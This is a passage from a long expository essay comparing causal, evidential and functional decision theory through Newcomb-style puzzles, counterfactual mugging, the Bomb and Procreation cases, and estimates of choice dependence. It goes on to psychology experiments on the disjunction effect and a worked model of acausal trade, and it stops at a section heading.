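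On a more modest description, the decision procedure has the control, and it runs in more than one place. The predictor runs it, or something that gives the same answer, when she models the agent, and so she fills the box. Later the agent runs it and takes the box. Each run affects only what comes after it, so the procedure cannot influence anything that happened before its earliest run. A choice made today cannot affect an event in 1900 unless somebody had by then modelled or carried out the reasoning behind it. The influence is also limited to choices the predictor can predict. A predictor who can tell that you will take one box may have no idea what you would draw on a whiteboard, in which case your drawing has no bearing on what she did. This seems the clearest available account of what "controlling the past" could mean, and it makes the idea much less exciting.

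An agent can also win Newcomb's million through ordinary causation alone. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation so good that the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. She thinks each is equally likely, and either way she cares only about how much money the real person gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, even under CDT. But this works only if the predictor uses such a simulation and the simulated agent cares about the real one, so it gives selfish twins no reason to cooperate.

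### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, dying is equivalent to losing $1,000,000 for the agent. The question is whether she should pay once she is safely in the city.

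Under CDT she should not pay, because paying can't bring her anything she doesn't already have. Under EDT she should not pay either, because learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. If she can foresee this while still in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. If the driver is 99% accurate with honest and dishonest passengers alike, someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. Someone who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

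EDT and FDT agree about the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem but disagree about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the city, the agent already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying gives her no further evidence of the rescue and an EDT agent has no reason to pay. An FDT agent pays because the driver's judgement in the desert depended on how she would reason at the cash machine. She doesn't think that paying causes the earlier rescue.

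Nearly everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays. In the desert, even a CDT agent would bind herself to pay if she could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an act is worth committing to in advance, it is also worth doing without a commitment, since commitments take foresight and often cost money. They also think that a good decision theory should recommend its own use, whereas a CDT agent would, given the chance, alter herself to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and say that being inconsistent over time can be rational. Their position is coherent, because it may be wise to accept a fortune for taking a pill that will make you do something silly tomorrow, even though doing it will still be silly.

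The example also involves gratitude and promises, so it is hard to tell why paying feels right. Schwarz argues that selfish agents who follow CDT do badly in some problems because they are selfish, and that CDT agents who care about others, or have enough pride to resist blackmail, can do well. Likewise, a CDT agent who cares about keeping her word will pay the driver. We can remove these motives by making the driver an unfeeling machine that asks you to burn the $1,000 when you arrive and will never know whether you did. Burning the money feels much less obviously right, though the payoffs are the same.

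Some defenders of paying deny that the agent gives up a sure $1,000. They divide the problem into two cases. A driver who is right 99% of the time is equivalent here to one who reads the agent perfectly 98% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. When the driver reads her perfectly, nobody can reach the city and then refuse to pay, so the alternative to paying is death. When the driver tosses a coin, refusing saves $1,000 if the agent gets a ride, or $500 on average. Across both cases, paying is better by 0.98 × $999,000 − 0.02 × $500, or $979,010, which is the difference between the two expected losses above.

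The obvious response is that an agent who is already in the city and refuses to pay must have met a driver who tossed a coin, and in that case refusing was right. Defenders answer that the driver's method was never up to her, so keeping her money can't make it true that the driver tossed a coin. This answer is reasonable, but it requires her to weigh the cases as she would have before the driver let her in. A causal decision theorist sees no reason to do that once the agent has arrived.

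### Seeing the million

Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem has no rescue or promise, and the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Under CDT and EDT, the agent compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. Most people think this is right.

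Under FDT, the agent takes only one box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this exactly equivalent to paying the driver, and distrust intuitions that favour paying in the desert but two-boxing here. To value each option, the agent imagines different outputs of her decision function for the input "both boxes are full". If she sees that box B is empty, the function receives a different input. Let *q* be the probability that she would then take both boxes and get $1,000.

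one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000

If box B is empty she should take both, so *q* is 1. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. (A misprint in the paper garbles part of the second sum.)

This calculation is odd because she can see the million while she is doing it. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box, and that her current reasoning would have existed only in the predictor's model of her. She still believes the million is there, but she asks which output of the function would be best across every situation in which that output matters.

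Schwarz objects that this gets the relevant "if" wrong. Suppose box B is empty. In ordinary English, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. Sometimes the "if" can also be given a "backtracking" reading, where you first ask what would have led you to take only box B, and so conclude that you would have found a million in it. Schwarz credits this point to Terry Horgan, but thinks the ordinary reading is more natural, especially if the predictor is not very reliable. He recommends that FDT's defenders stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and talk only about what would happen if FDT gave a different output.

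That would be an improvement, because it removes the suggestion that the agent can fill an empty box by reaching for it. (Under the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares give the predictor, an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes both boxes anyway.) But it also makes FDT less persuasive, because a person deciding what to do with a full box may not care what would have been true if FDT were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. An EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because without one she would two-box and the predictor would probably leave box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to lose by learning something true. An FDT agent has no use for the blindfold, because she would take one box with or without it.

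### Counterfactual mugging

In both of these problems, the agent who pays or one-boxes usually gets the benefit herself. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging removes that benefit too. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains all this and asks for the $100. She will never make this offer again.

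An agent who updates on seeing the coin land tails gives tails a probability of 1 and heads a probability of 0. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses. Knowing that the predictor modelled her reasoning perfectly does not change her decision, because that model would have earned her money only if the coin had landed heads.

An updateless agent asks which policy looked best before the toss:

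pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

refuse on tails: $0

The agent pays, though she knows that the coin landed tails. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, whichever policy the agent has, then before the coin is tossed the expected value of paying is *r* × $5,000 − $50 and that of refusing is (1 − *r*) × $5,000. Paying is therefore the better policy whenever *r* is above 0.505.

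This shows why logical dependence is not enough to make an agent pay. She must also keep giving weight to the outcome that her observation has ruled out. An agent who follows FDT but updates on what she sees would cooperate with her twin and still keep her $100 here. Cooperating benefits her in a situation she may really be in, but after tails she knows she is not in the situation where paying would have helped her.

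### What this means for other branches

Whether anyone receives the $10,000 depends on whether the heads branch exists. If the predictor used a quantum measurement as the coin and the many-worlds interpretation is true, there is a branch in which it landed heads, and the agent's counterpart there is $10,000 richer. The predictor in that branch acted on her model of what the agent would do after tails, and the $100 never reached her. Someone who cares about their counterparts could find this a good reason to pay, since a loss of $100 in one branch goes with a gain of $10,000 in another.

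If the universe is very large, a distant region may also contain a similar predictor who made the same offer to a similar agent, but whose coin landed heads. There, too, a real person may receive the money. But the two agents share no history, so the case for paying requires some reason to think that the distant predictor's model and the agent's own reasoning compute the answer to the same question.

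If there is only one world and an ordinary coin lands tails, heads never happens and nobody gets the $10,000. The agent pays only because paying was the better policy before the toss. Another version replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the agent has not yet worked out, with odd standing for tails and even for heads. If the digit turns out to be odd, it is odd in every quantum branch and distant region, so the reward belongs to a situation that was never possible. An updateless agent still pays, because she judges policies from before she knew the digit.

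Some updateless theorists describe all these cases in the same way. They treat the agent's reasoning as an abstract computation that occurs in many places, and its output helps determine which multiverse (the whole collection of branches, including hers) exists. She doesn't act on other branches from inside her own. If the researcher withholds her finding, counterparts who share her reasoning and evidence withhold theirs too, each by an ordinary decision with ordinary effects, but her decision doesn't make a paper disappear from a journal in another branch. Counterparts who have seen different evidence run the same reasoning on a different input, so what they do is connected with what she does only through a policy that covers both inputs.

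This is coherent, and it doesn't imply that messages pass between branches. But it assumes that a human decision comes from an abstract computation. Quantum events in the brain might tip a close decision. If so, whatever the researcher concluded, some of her counterparts would publish and others would withhold, and her reasoning would determine at most how many did each. As with the calculators and the cosmic ray, chance weakens the dependence without necessarily removing it. How much remains is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from decision to decision.

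### Accepting a known loss

In William MacAskill's Bomb case, from his 2019 critique of FDT, this way of choosing leads an agent to burn to death. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will go off if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation showed the agent taking the right one. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right box, and so had put a bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will learn from her example or treat her differently because of it.

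Under CDT and EDT she pays the $100 and lives. Under FDT she takes the left box, because an agent who does so has only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding a bomb there. That makes it the better policy unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks taking the left box violates an obvious principle, that if you are certain what each option will give you, you should choose the one that gives you the most.

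Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result, though they do not discuss this case. They say that an FDT agent takes the best action even if this means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". For example, she would refuse to pay a blackmailer who had wrongly predicted that she would give in, and would suffer a much greater loss as a result. A defender can add that, of a trillion trillion agents who take the left box, all but about one save $100 and never see a bomb. If the predictor's simulation was detailed enough, an agent looking at the note might suspect that she is the simulation and that nobody will burn.

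Neither reply is fully satisfying. The agent's suspicion that she is being simulated helps only if she cares more about the real person than about herself. The point about averages is correct, but it concerns which policy to adopt, and the agent in front of the bomb wants to know what to do now. Still, the example relies on an intuition about odds that nobody has experienced. In real life, a person who seemed to be in her position would have far better reason to doubt the note, or the account of the predictor's record, than to believe she had encountered a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error.

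Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case without a predictor, called Procreation. An agent is deciding whether to have a child. She is sure a child would make her life miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance she would never have been born. So under FDT she has a child and is miserable.

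Suppose, for illustration, that a life without children is worth 100 to her, a life with them 40, and never existing 0. Let *m* be the probability that her father decided as FDT recommends and that her existence depended on it. If FDT recommends having a child, she exists and gets 40. If FDT recommends not having one, she exists with probability 1 − *m*, so the expected value is (1 − *m*) × 100. Having a child is therefore better whenever *m* is above 0.6. Under CDT she takes her existence for granted, compares 100 with 40, and has no child.

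One commenter on Schwarz's article argued that the story can't be consistent. If her father had a child only because he reasoned in this way about his own father, the grandfather must have done the same, and so on back through the generations. But there must be a first ancestor who had no such reason and would have refused to have a child. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the dependence to be perfect, so the case is possible. He added that he could not see how FDT agents do better in it, even statistically.

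The regress still shows a gap in FDT. The first ancestor did not owe his existence to an FDT agent, so he had different information and faced a different decision, and FDT could give him a different answer. His son's problem then also differs from the one in the story, since the son's existence did not depend on the reasoning he is using. Schwarz's result requires the father's choice to depend on the same output as the agent's, even though their family histories differ. A defender of FDT could reject that dependence, but would have to say how similar two decisions must be before one function governs both, and FDT does not supply a rule for this.

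Whether CDT or FDT agents do better depends on whom you count. Among people who exist and face the choice, those who follow CDT have happier lives. FDT looks better only if never being born counts as a loss to someone. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should be judged by how its followers fare across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, and by this test selfish CDT agents generally do better. Yudkowsky and Soares would count the problems an agent avoids because of how she decides. If you see $1,000,000 in a transparent box, you will be richer if you take both boxes, but people who would do so rarely see it. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his test is the right one, and nothing in FDT proves that Yudkowsky and Soares's test is right either.

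Anyone who sides with FDT also has to say from what point of view the agent should judge her policies. In counterfactual mugging, the natural answer is just before the coin toss, when she knows about the offer but not the result. But she might hear of the offer only after the coin has landed, and then there was never such a time. Before she had heard of this predictor, she had no particular reason to expect one who rewards people for paying rather than one who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse. If she thought the two were equally likely and equally accurate, the rewards would cancel out, and the best policy would be to keep her $100.

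## Which other agents' choices depend on yours

How much another agent's choice depends on yours varies with what the two of you have in common. To compare degrees of dependence, let *d* be the probability that the other agent does X if you do X, minus the probability that they do X if you don't. For a perfect twin, who cooperates exactly when you do, *d* is 1, and for someone who always does the opposite, it is −1. If the other agent would cooperate 95% of the time whatever you did, *d* is 0, even though they are very likely to cooperate.

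In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let *a* be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent does, and *b* the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent defects. Her expected winnings are

cooperate: *a* × $1,000,000

defect: *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is better when *a* − *b*, which is *d*, is above 0.001. Under CDT, *d* is 0 for anyone she can't causally influence.

The threshold is low only because the stakes are so lopsided. *On Functional Decision Theory* uses prison sentences instead. If both prisoners stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the twin is equally likely to match the agent's choice whether the agent confesses or stays silent. Silence then shortens the agent's expected sentence only if that probability is above 5/7, which is equivalent to *d*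 being above about 0.43.

### From an exact copy to a stranger

An exact copy with the same memories, facing the same problem, shares everything that goes into the decision, so *d* is 1, as it was for the program and its locked-away copy. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, notes that only differences that matter to the problem count. A clock showing a different time in the copy's room therefore doesn't change *d* unless the payoffs depend on the time. Topper adds that a decision procedure may recommend tossing a coin. Both copies will then toss one, but the coins may land differently, so *d* is 1 for the decision to toss and 0 for the acts that follow.

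*Notes on Can you control the past* denies that there is any further fact about which of several running copies is "you". On that view, one algorithm makes one choice in two places, so the agent isn't determining somebody else's choice. FDT doesn't require that view. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent imagines every instance of her decision function changing together, which she can do while being sure which body is hers.

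Much of this dependence disappears if the copy has a different input. If two identical calculators work on different sums, you can't infer one answer from the other. The copies share a function, but a function can give unrelated or even opposite answers to different inputs. In the game where copies numbered 1 and 2 win by answering with different letters, a good policy makes *d* equal to −1.

*On Functional Decision Theory* raises the related question of whether an agent who imagines a different answer to problem P may hold fixed her answer to problem P′, when FDT answers the two problems differently. Holding it fixed leaves a copy with slightly different evidence out of her calculation, but letting it vary could lead her to choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. Choosing a whole policy avoids the dilemma, but *d* then depends on which policies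 she considers. If the researcher is choosing between "publish everything" and "withhold everything", *d* is 1 for a copy who has made a different finding. If she considers every combination of answers to the two findings, her answer to one does not settle her answer to the other.

A predictor needs a good model of the agent but need not resemble her. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, although the model could also be a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper. The agent and the model give the same answer, so her choice settles the prediction. How the predictor uses the prediction depends on its own aims. A predictor that is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, gives a *d* of 0.98.

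*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects to the suggestion that you might be the predictor's simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and a conscious person would then know she isn't the simulation. But FDT doesn't depend on her being unsure. It would still apply if the predictor worked out her choice on scratch paper, even though she knows she isn't a set of notes.

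Two researchers who trained under the same supervisor share methods, evidence and habits of argument, but they don't really run the same function from start to finish. As a crude estimate, suppose there is a 30% chance that the same considerations decide both choices, and that otherwise the two choose independently. Then *d* is 0.3, which is more than enough in the million-dollar game but too little in the prison version if each would otherwise be as likely to confess as not.

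Some of what they share may also be the wrong kind of similarity for FDT. If their supervisor made them both cautious, that similarity has a common cause, like two calculators that are pink because they came from the same factory batch. If they both find and follow the same argument, that is closer to two calculators computing the same sum. These two kinds of similarity would be very hard to separate in practice, though FDT's defenders seem to want it to recommend cooperating with a near-copy.

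A selfish stranger who follows CDT defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever the other player does. She would do the same against anyone, so *d* is 0. It is also 0 for a generous stranger who cooperates with everyone, and a selfish agent does better by defecting against her. The stranger and the agent may do the same arithmetic on the same payoffs, but they don't use the same reasoning to get from the payoffs to a choice. The agent's choice can affect the stranger's only if the stranger tries to predict it, in which case she should be treated as a predictor who follows a different theory.

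### Two ways to read *d*

The word "if" in the definition of *d* means different things under EDT and FDT. An EDT agent uses a conditional probability, which is how likely the other party is to do X given that she does X. An FDT agent uses a logical counterfactual and asks how likely the other party would be to do X if her decision function returned X.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a person who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that a sensible person took the $1, you will suspect she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been $99 poorer.

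*d* can be lower under EDT than under FDT, even though an agent imagines more of the world changing under EDT. Suppose two copies share a function, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing the opposite of what it returns. Under FDT, *d* is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Under EDT, the agent conditions on her act, which is imperfect evidence of what the function returned. If she starts out thinking that "cooperate" and "defect" are equally likely outputs, *d* is 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64. If she is already 99% sure that the function returns "cooperate", then defecting would probably mean that she had done the opposite of what it returned. Her copy would still be likely to cooperate, so *d* is only about 0.07.

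The two readings can also differ in the other direction. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a predictor who bases predictions on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose 90% of Scots and 10% of the English take one box, and the predictor fills box B only for Scots. The agent was adopted and thinks she is equally likely to be Scottish or English. Under EDT, taking one box is good evidence that she is Scottish, and *d* is 0.8. Under FDT, *d* is 0, because the predictor did not consult anything that computes what the agent computes. If the agent then finds her birth certificate, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and *d* is 0 under EDT too.

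| The other party | *d* under EDT | *d* under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, no errors | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, 10% errors, agent undecided | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Copy, 10% errors, agent 99% sure she will cooperate | About 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Predictor who goes by nationality, agent unsure of hers | 0.8 | 0 |
| Predictor who goes by nationality, agent sure of hers | 0 | 0 |

A follower of EDT could close the gap in the copying cases by conditioning on the conclusion of her reasoning instead of on her physical action, but this would not help with the nationality case.

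MacAskill argues that FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although one-boxing was supposed to be one of its selling points. A predictor only has to do better than chance to set up a Newcomb problem, and most ways of doing that involve nothing like the agent's algorithm. She could look at the agent's past behavior, or paint the transparent box green, knowing that the agent loves green and will struggle to leave it behind. Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, suggested accepting this conclusion. MacAskill answers that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

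That is a fair reply to anyone who accepted FDT because one-boxers get rich, but the example of past behaviour is less convincing. If the agent's earlier choices came from the same decision function, a predictor could learn about that function from a record of them, much as it could from notes on scratch paper.

### Whether there is a fact about the algorithm

FDT also requires a fact about whether two systems compute the same thing. MacAskill and other critics deny that physics settles this. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours would not and omits it where ours would show one. Perhaps the sign means what it means to us, and the machine works out each answer and then negates it. Or perhaps the sign marks positive numbers there, and the machine runs our algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical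 processes here, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to read the display. The same would apply to a predictor's simulation of you, so whether you should take one box or two under FDT would depend on how the simulation's symbols are read.

The calculator example doesn't quite support this conclusion. However you read the minus sign, both displays would change if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum, and subjunctive dependence requires only that. But MacAskill has a more radical version of the argument. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs any algorithm that its states can be mapped onto, and there are very many mappings. If part of the US economy happened to map onto the agent's decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

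The obvious remedy is to rule out mappings that someone could construct only after the fact. You can pair the states of the economy with the steps of a decision only if you already know the steps, and the pairing will probably fail when the function gets a new input. A good model of the agent gives the right answer even for untried inputs. This requirement would exclude the economy and keep the predictor, but it is far from a full theory of when two people run the same algorithm.

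Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the indeterminacy troubles other decision theories too. EDT, for example, is difficult to apply when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. Similarly, anyone who thinks that being in pain consists of running certain computations already needs there to be a fact about which computations a brain runs. These replies show that the problem isn't unique to FDT, but they don't identify a fact that settles which computations a physical system runs.

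One can also treat the dependence as part of the agent's own beliefs about the world, like her other probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether computations really exist as objects, and say they speak of a shared function only to simplify the explanation. Treating the dependence as a belief weakens the objection, but it also lets two agents assign quite different values to *d* when neither has made a mistake.

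*On Functional Decision Theory* suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses X. This supposition involves no impossible mathematics, and it works well for predictors, because a predictor who studied her would have noticed if she had been a different kind of person. It doesn't work for a twin on the far side of the universe, because supposing that one of them is a different kind of person doesn't change the other. Functional decision theory most needs a shared algorithm for cooperation between distant strangers, and this substitute doesn't provide one.

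### Small differences

MacAskill also objects that tiny differences between systems should not reverse FDT's advice. In his example, a physical condition, S, makes people inclined to take one box and also causes there to be money in box B. S is like the smoking lesion, so under FDT the agent takes both boxes. But if a clerk examines S, works out that the person will take one box, and puts the money in, the clerk looks like a predictor, so under FDT the agent presumably takes only box B. The clerk might only half understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all, or S itself could become more and more elaborate until it resembled a mind making predictions. The advice has to change at some point between these cases, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a minute physical change could matter so much.

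Any theory that picks the best option can reverse its advice after a slight change in value, such as when one option is worth 1 and the other 0.999. A small change in causal structure can also reverse CDT's advice. But in those cases the options are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes, so the choice between them matters little. MacAskill's example is a more serious problem if *d* jumps from 0 to 0.98, because two-boxing then goes from being $1,000 better to being almost $1,000,000 worse.

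Uncertainty can smooth out the jump. If the agent gives probability *c* to the clerk's reasoning depending on hers, and the clerk is otherwise as accurate as Newcomb's predictor, then *d* is *c* × 0.98, which rises gradually as the clerk becomes more astute. The advice changes when *c* passes about one in a thousand, where the two options are worth the same. This is a good answer if there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about. If MacAskill is right that no fact settles which algorithm the clerk runs, it is hard to say what *c* is the probability of. A defender would then have to say that dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares lean that way when they say that an imperfect model weakens the link without eliminating it, but they don't say how to measure what is left.

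### How people play the prisoner's dilemma

Psychologists have looked at whether people behave as if their choices were linked. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), participants saw the payoffs and played a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the experimenters told players that they had been picked at random for a "bonus group", whose members saw the opponent's move before choosing. This let the experimenters compare choices made when the player knew the opponent had defected, knew the opponent had cooperated, or didn't know the opponent's move.

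Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. The last figure is strange because the other player must have done one or the other. If not knowing just meant allowing for both possibilities, the rate would fall between 3% and 16%. Psychologists call this pattern the disjunction effect.

*A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) compares these results with two replications, by Croson in 1999 and by Li and Taplan in 2002, and reports a new experiment with 88 students. The table shows rates of cooperating, converted from the paper's rates of competing.

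| Experiment | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1992 | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson, 1999 | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplan, 2002 | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | 9% | 16% | 34% |

The effect has the same direction every time, but in Croson's data it is only two percentage points. (The "quantum" in the 2006 title refers to the mathematics of a model of thinking and has nothing to do with quantum branches. The model has four adjustable parameters and matches the students' three percentages closely, which is less impressive than it sounds.)

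Shafir and Tversky suggested that the players were engaged in quasi-magical thinking. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes a quasi-magical thinker as someone who behaves as if her action could affect something it can't, without believing that it does. A player who feels that a like-minded opponent will do whatever she does has a motive to cooperate, but loses it once she knows the opponent's move. Shafir and Tversky interpreted Newcomb's problem similarly.

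This looks a lot like reasoning with *d*. In a sample game from the 2006 paper, both players get 20 if they cooperate and 10 if they compete. If only one competes, she gets 25 and the other gets 5. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when *d* is above one third. A player who put *d* above one third before learning the other player's move, and at 0 afterward, would behave as the theory of quasi-magical thinking predicts.

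The experiments still give no reason to think that the players' choices were linked. In the original study and in Li and Taplan's, participants thought they were playing other people but were playing a computer. Busemeyer and colleagues told their students that the opponent was a computer, and the students still cooperated about twice as often when they didn't know its move as when they knew it had cooperated. Perhaps they felt that the computer was like-minded too. If so, feeling that another player is like-minded is a poor guide to whether that player shares your reasoning.

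Shafir and Tversky also found a disjunction effect in a gamble with no opponent. They asked people to imagine having just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and asked whether they would play again. Of those who knew they had won the first round, 69% chose to play again, as did 59% of those who knew they had lost. Only 36% did when they didn't know the result. There was no other player whose choice could be correlated with theirs, so some of the effect may come from how people handle uncertainty in general.

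*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) lists other explanations. People who don't know the opponent's move may not think through each possibility, or may pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs. Its own results point to a bias towards helping others, which changes with how much players know. None of these explanations requires one player's choice to depend on the other's.

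To estimate *d* from behaviour, an experimenter would have to compare, across pairs of people, how often one cooperates when the other does with how often she cooperates when the other doesn't. A cooperation rate alone doesn't show this difference. A follower of EDT could use a high value of *d* for researchers with the same training, but a follower of FDT would still want to know whether it came from shared reasoning or from something more like a lesion.

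### Disagreeing about *d*

Two people can therefore estimate different values of *d* from the same evidence. Suppose two allies are considering a small sacrifice, in the hope that a distant third party will do them a favour in return. One ally thinks the favour has a 90% chance if they make the sacrifice and a 30% chance if they don't, so her *d* is 0.6. The other thinks the chances are 50% and 45%, so hers is 0.05. If they make the sacrifice, they will never find out what would have happened had they refused, so they can check only one of the two probabilities behind each estimate against what happens. If the third party is far enough away, they can't check either probability.

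Some people who work on acausal trade think the allies can still make progress. Each ally got her figures from general rules of thumb, which she also uses on questions with checkable answers. The two could test both sets of rules on many such questions in mathematics and trust the set with the better record. They could also pool their rules from the start and test them together. This would take more work, but it would catch a rule that had looked good only because the others in its set were worse.

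The weak point is the assumption that a good record on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. Supporters admit this, and say that all learning relies on past success carrying over to new cases. That is true, but ordinary learners eventually get evidence that a rule has stopped working, and the allies would not. Testing could also lead the allies to work out what the third party does, and their choice would then no longer be evidence about it. On EDT, *d* would drop to 0, as it does for a player who sees the opponent's move.

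Others think the allies are wrong to treat *d* as something fixed to discover. Agents might instead create a correlation by letting the same separate procedure, a sort of shared contract, guide their choices. The allies would then need to agree on a procedure and be confident that the third party was also following it, which may be no easier than discovering *d*.

Disagreement about *d* is even harder to resolve when the two people are playing against each other. Each wants to know how the other's choice varies with her own, so they are asking different questions. In the game with payoffs of 20 and 10, if one player puts *d* at 0.6 and the other puts it at 0.1, the first will cooperate and get 5, while the second will compete and get 25. Exact copies with the same information would have calculated the same *d*. So if the first player learns the other's estimate before she chooses, she has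 a reason to lower her own, because the difference shows that they are not following the same reasoning.

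## How trade without contact is supposed to work

Twins in a prisoner's dilemma face the same choice and want the same kind of reward. In acausal trade, the parties may have different goals and resources, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists.

Traders without contact can't send each other anything, so they can trade only in things that people value from a distance. Suppose Anna lives in a region with plenty of good stone, where trees grow badly. Ben's region has rich soil but no stone, and it is so far away that light from one will never reach the other. Anna wants forests to exist, wherever they are, and Ben wants the same for statues. Anna could carve a statue and Ben could plant a forest, though neither would ever see what the other made. Caring about distant things is common, since people give money to strangers in countries they will never visit. But someone who cares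 only about her own surroundings has no reason to trade this way.

### From inference to payment

Anna has to do nearly all the work in her head. She first infers that someone like Ben probably exists, perhaps because the universe is very large and her own kind of mind arose in it, and then infers what he wants. Next she models his policy to find out whether he would plant a forest only if he expected her to carve a statue. She looks for a deal that he would also settle on, such as one statue for one forest. Finally, she has to carve the statue. Ben has to go through the same steps about her.

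Carving the statue doesn't help Anna get the forest if Ben would plant it anyway or would never plant it. She has a reason to carve only to the extent that his choice depends on hers, which *d* measures.

Keeping her side of the deal can look foolish when the time comes, because nothing she does then will cause Ben to plant anything. The usual answer is that a good enough model of Anna would predict any last-minute change of mind, so Ben could tell if she was going to back out and wouldn't plant. Her position is like that of Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached the city, except that Anna never learns whether Ben planted anything.

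Suppose Anna loses 1 unit of value by carving and values the forest at 10, and Ben's figures are the same. If both keep the deal, each gains 9. The table shows how Anna's expected gain changes as she adds doubts about each step in turn.

| What has to go right | Chance, if the earlier steps went right | Chance of everything so far | Anna's expected gain from carving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is in doubt | – | 1 | 9 |
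| Ben exists | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7 |
| She knows what he wants | 0.7 | 0.56 | 4.6 |
| He models her well enough for his choice to depend on hers | 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| They settle on the same deal | 0.6 | 0.168 | 0.68 |
| He keeps his side | 0.5 | 0.084 | −0.16 |

None of these invented chances is tiny, but together they turn a gain of 9 into a small loss. If Ben's choice is independent of hers whenever a step fails, her *d* is the last chance in the third column, and she should carve only if *d* is above 0.1.

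Traders who can vary the size of their gifts will also give less when they are unsure that the other exists. Suppose a gift of size *x* is worth *x* to the recipient and reduces the giver's own payoff by *x*²/2, and both traders will choose the same size. If both are certain that the other exists, each does best by giving 1, for a net gain of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists with probability *p*, the expected gain is *p* × *x* − *x*²/2, which is highest when *x* equals *p*. When *p* is one half, each gives half as much and expects to gain 1/8. Halving the probability cuts the expected gain to a quarter because the gift each trader hopes to receive is both smaller and less likely to exist. Stuart Armstrong studied effects of this kind in a 2017 sequence of posts, using a toy model in which players with different goals are unsure whether the others exist. *Modeling evidential cooperation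 in large worlds* (2023) singles out the sequence as the most important related work.

### Similar agents, mutual models and shared code

People use the name "acausal trade" for three mechanisms that need quite different things to be true.

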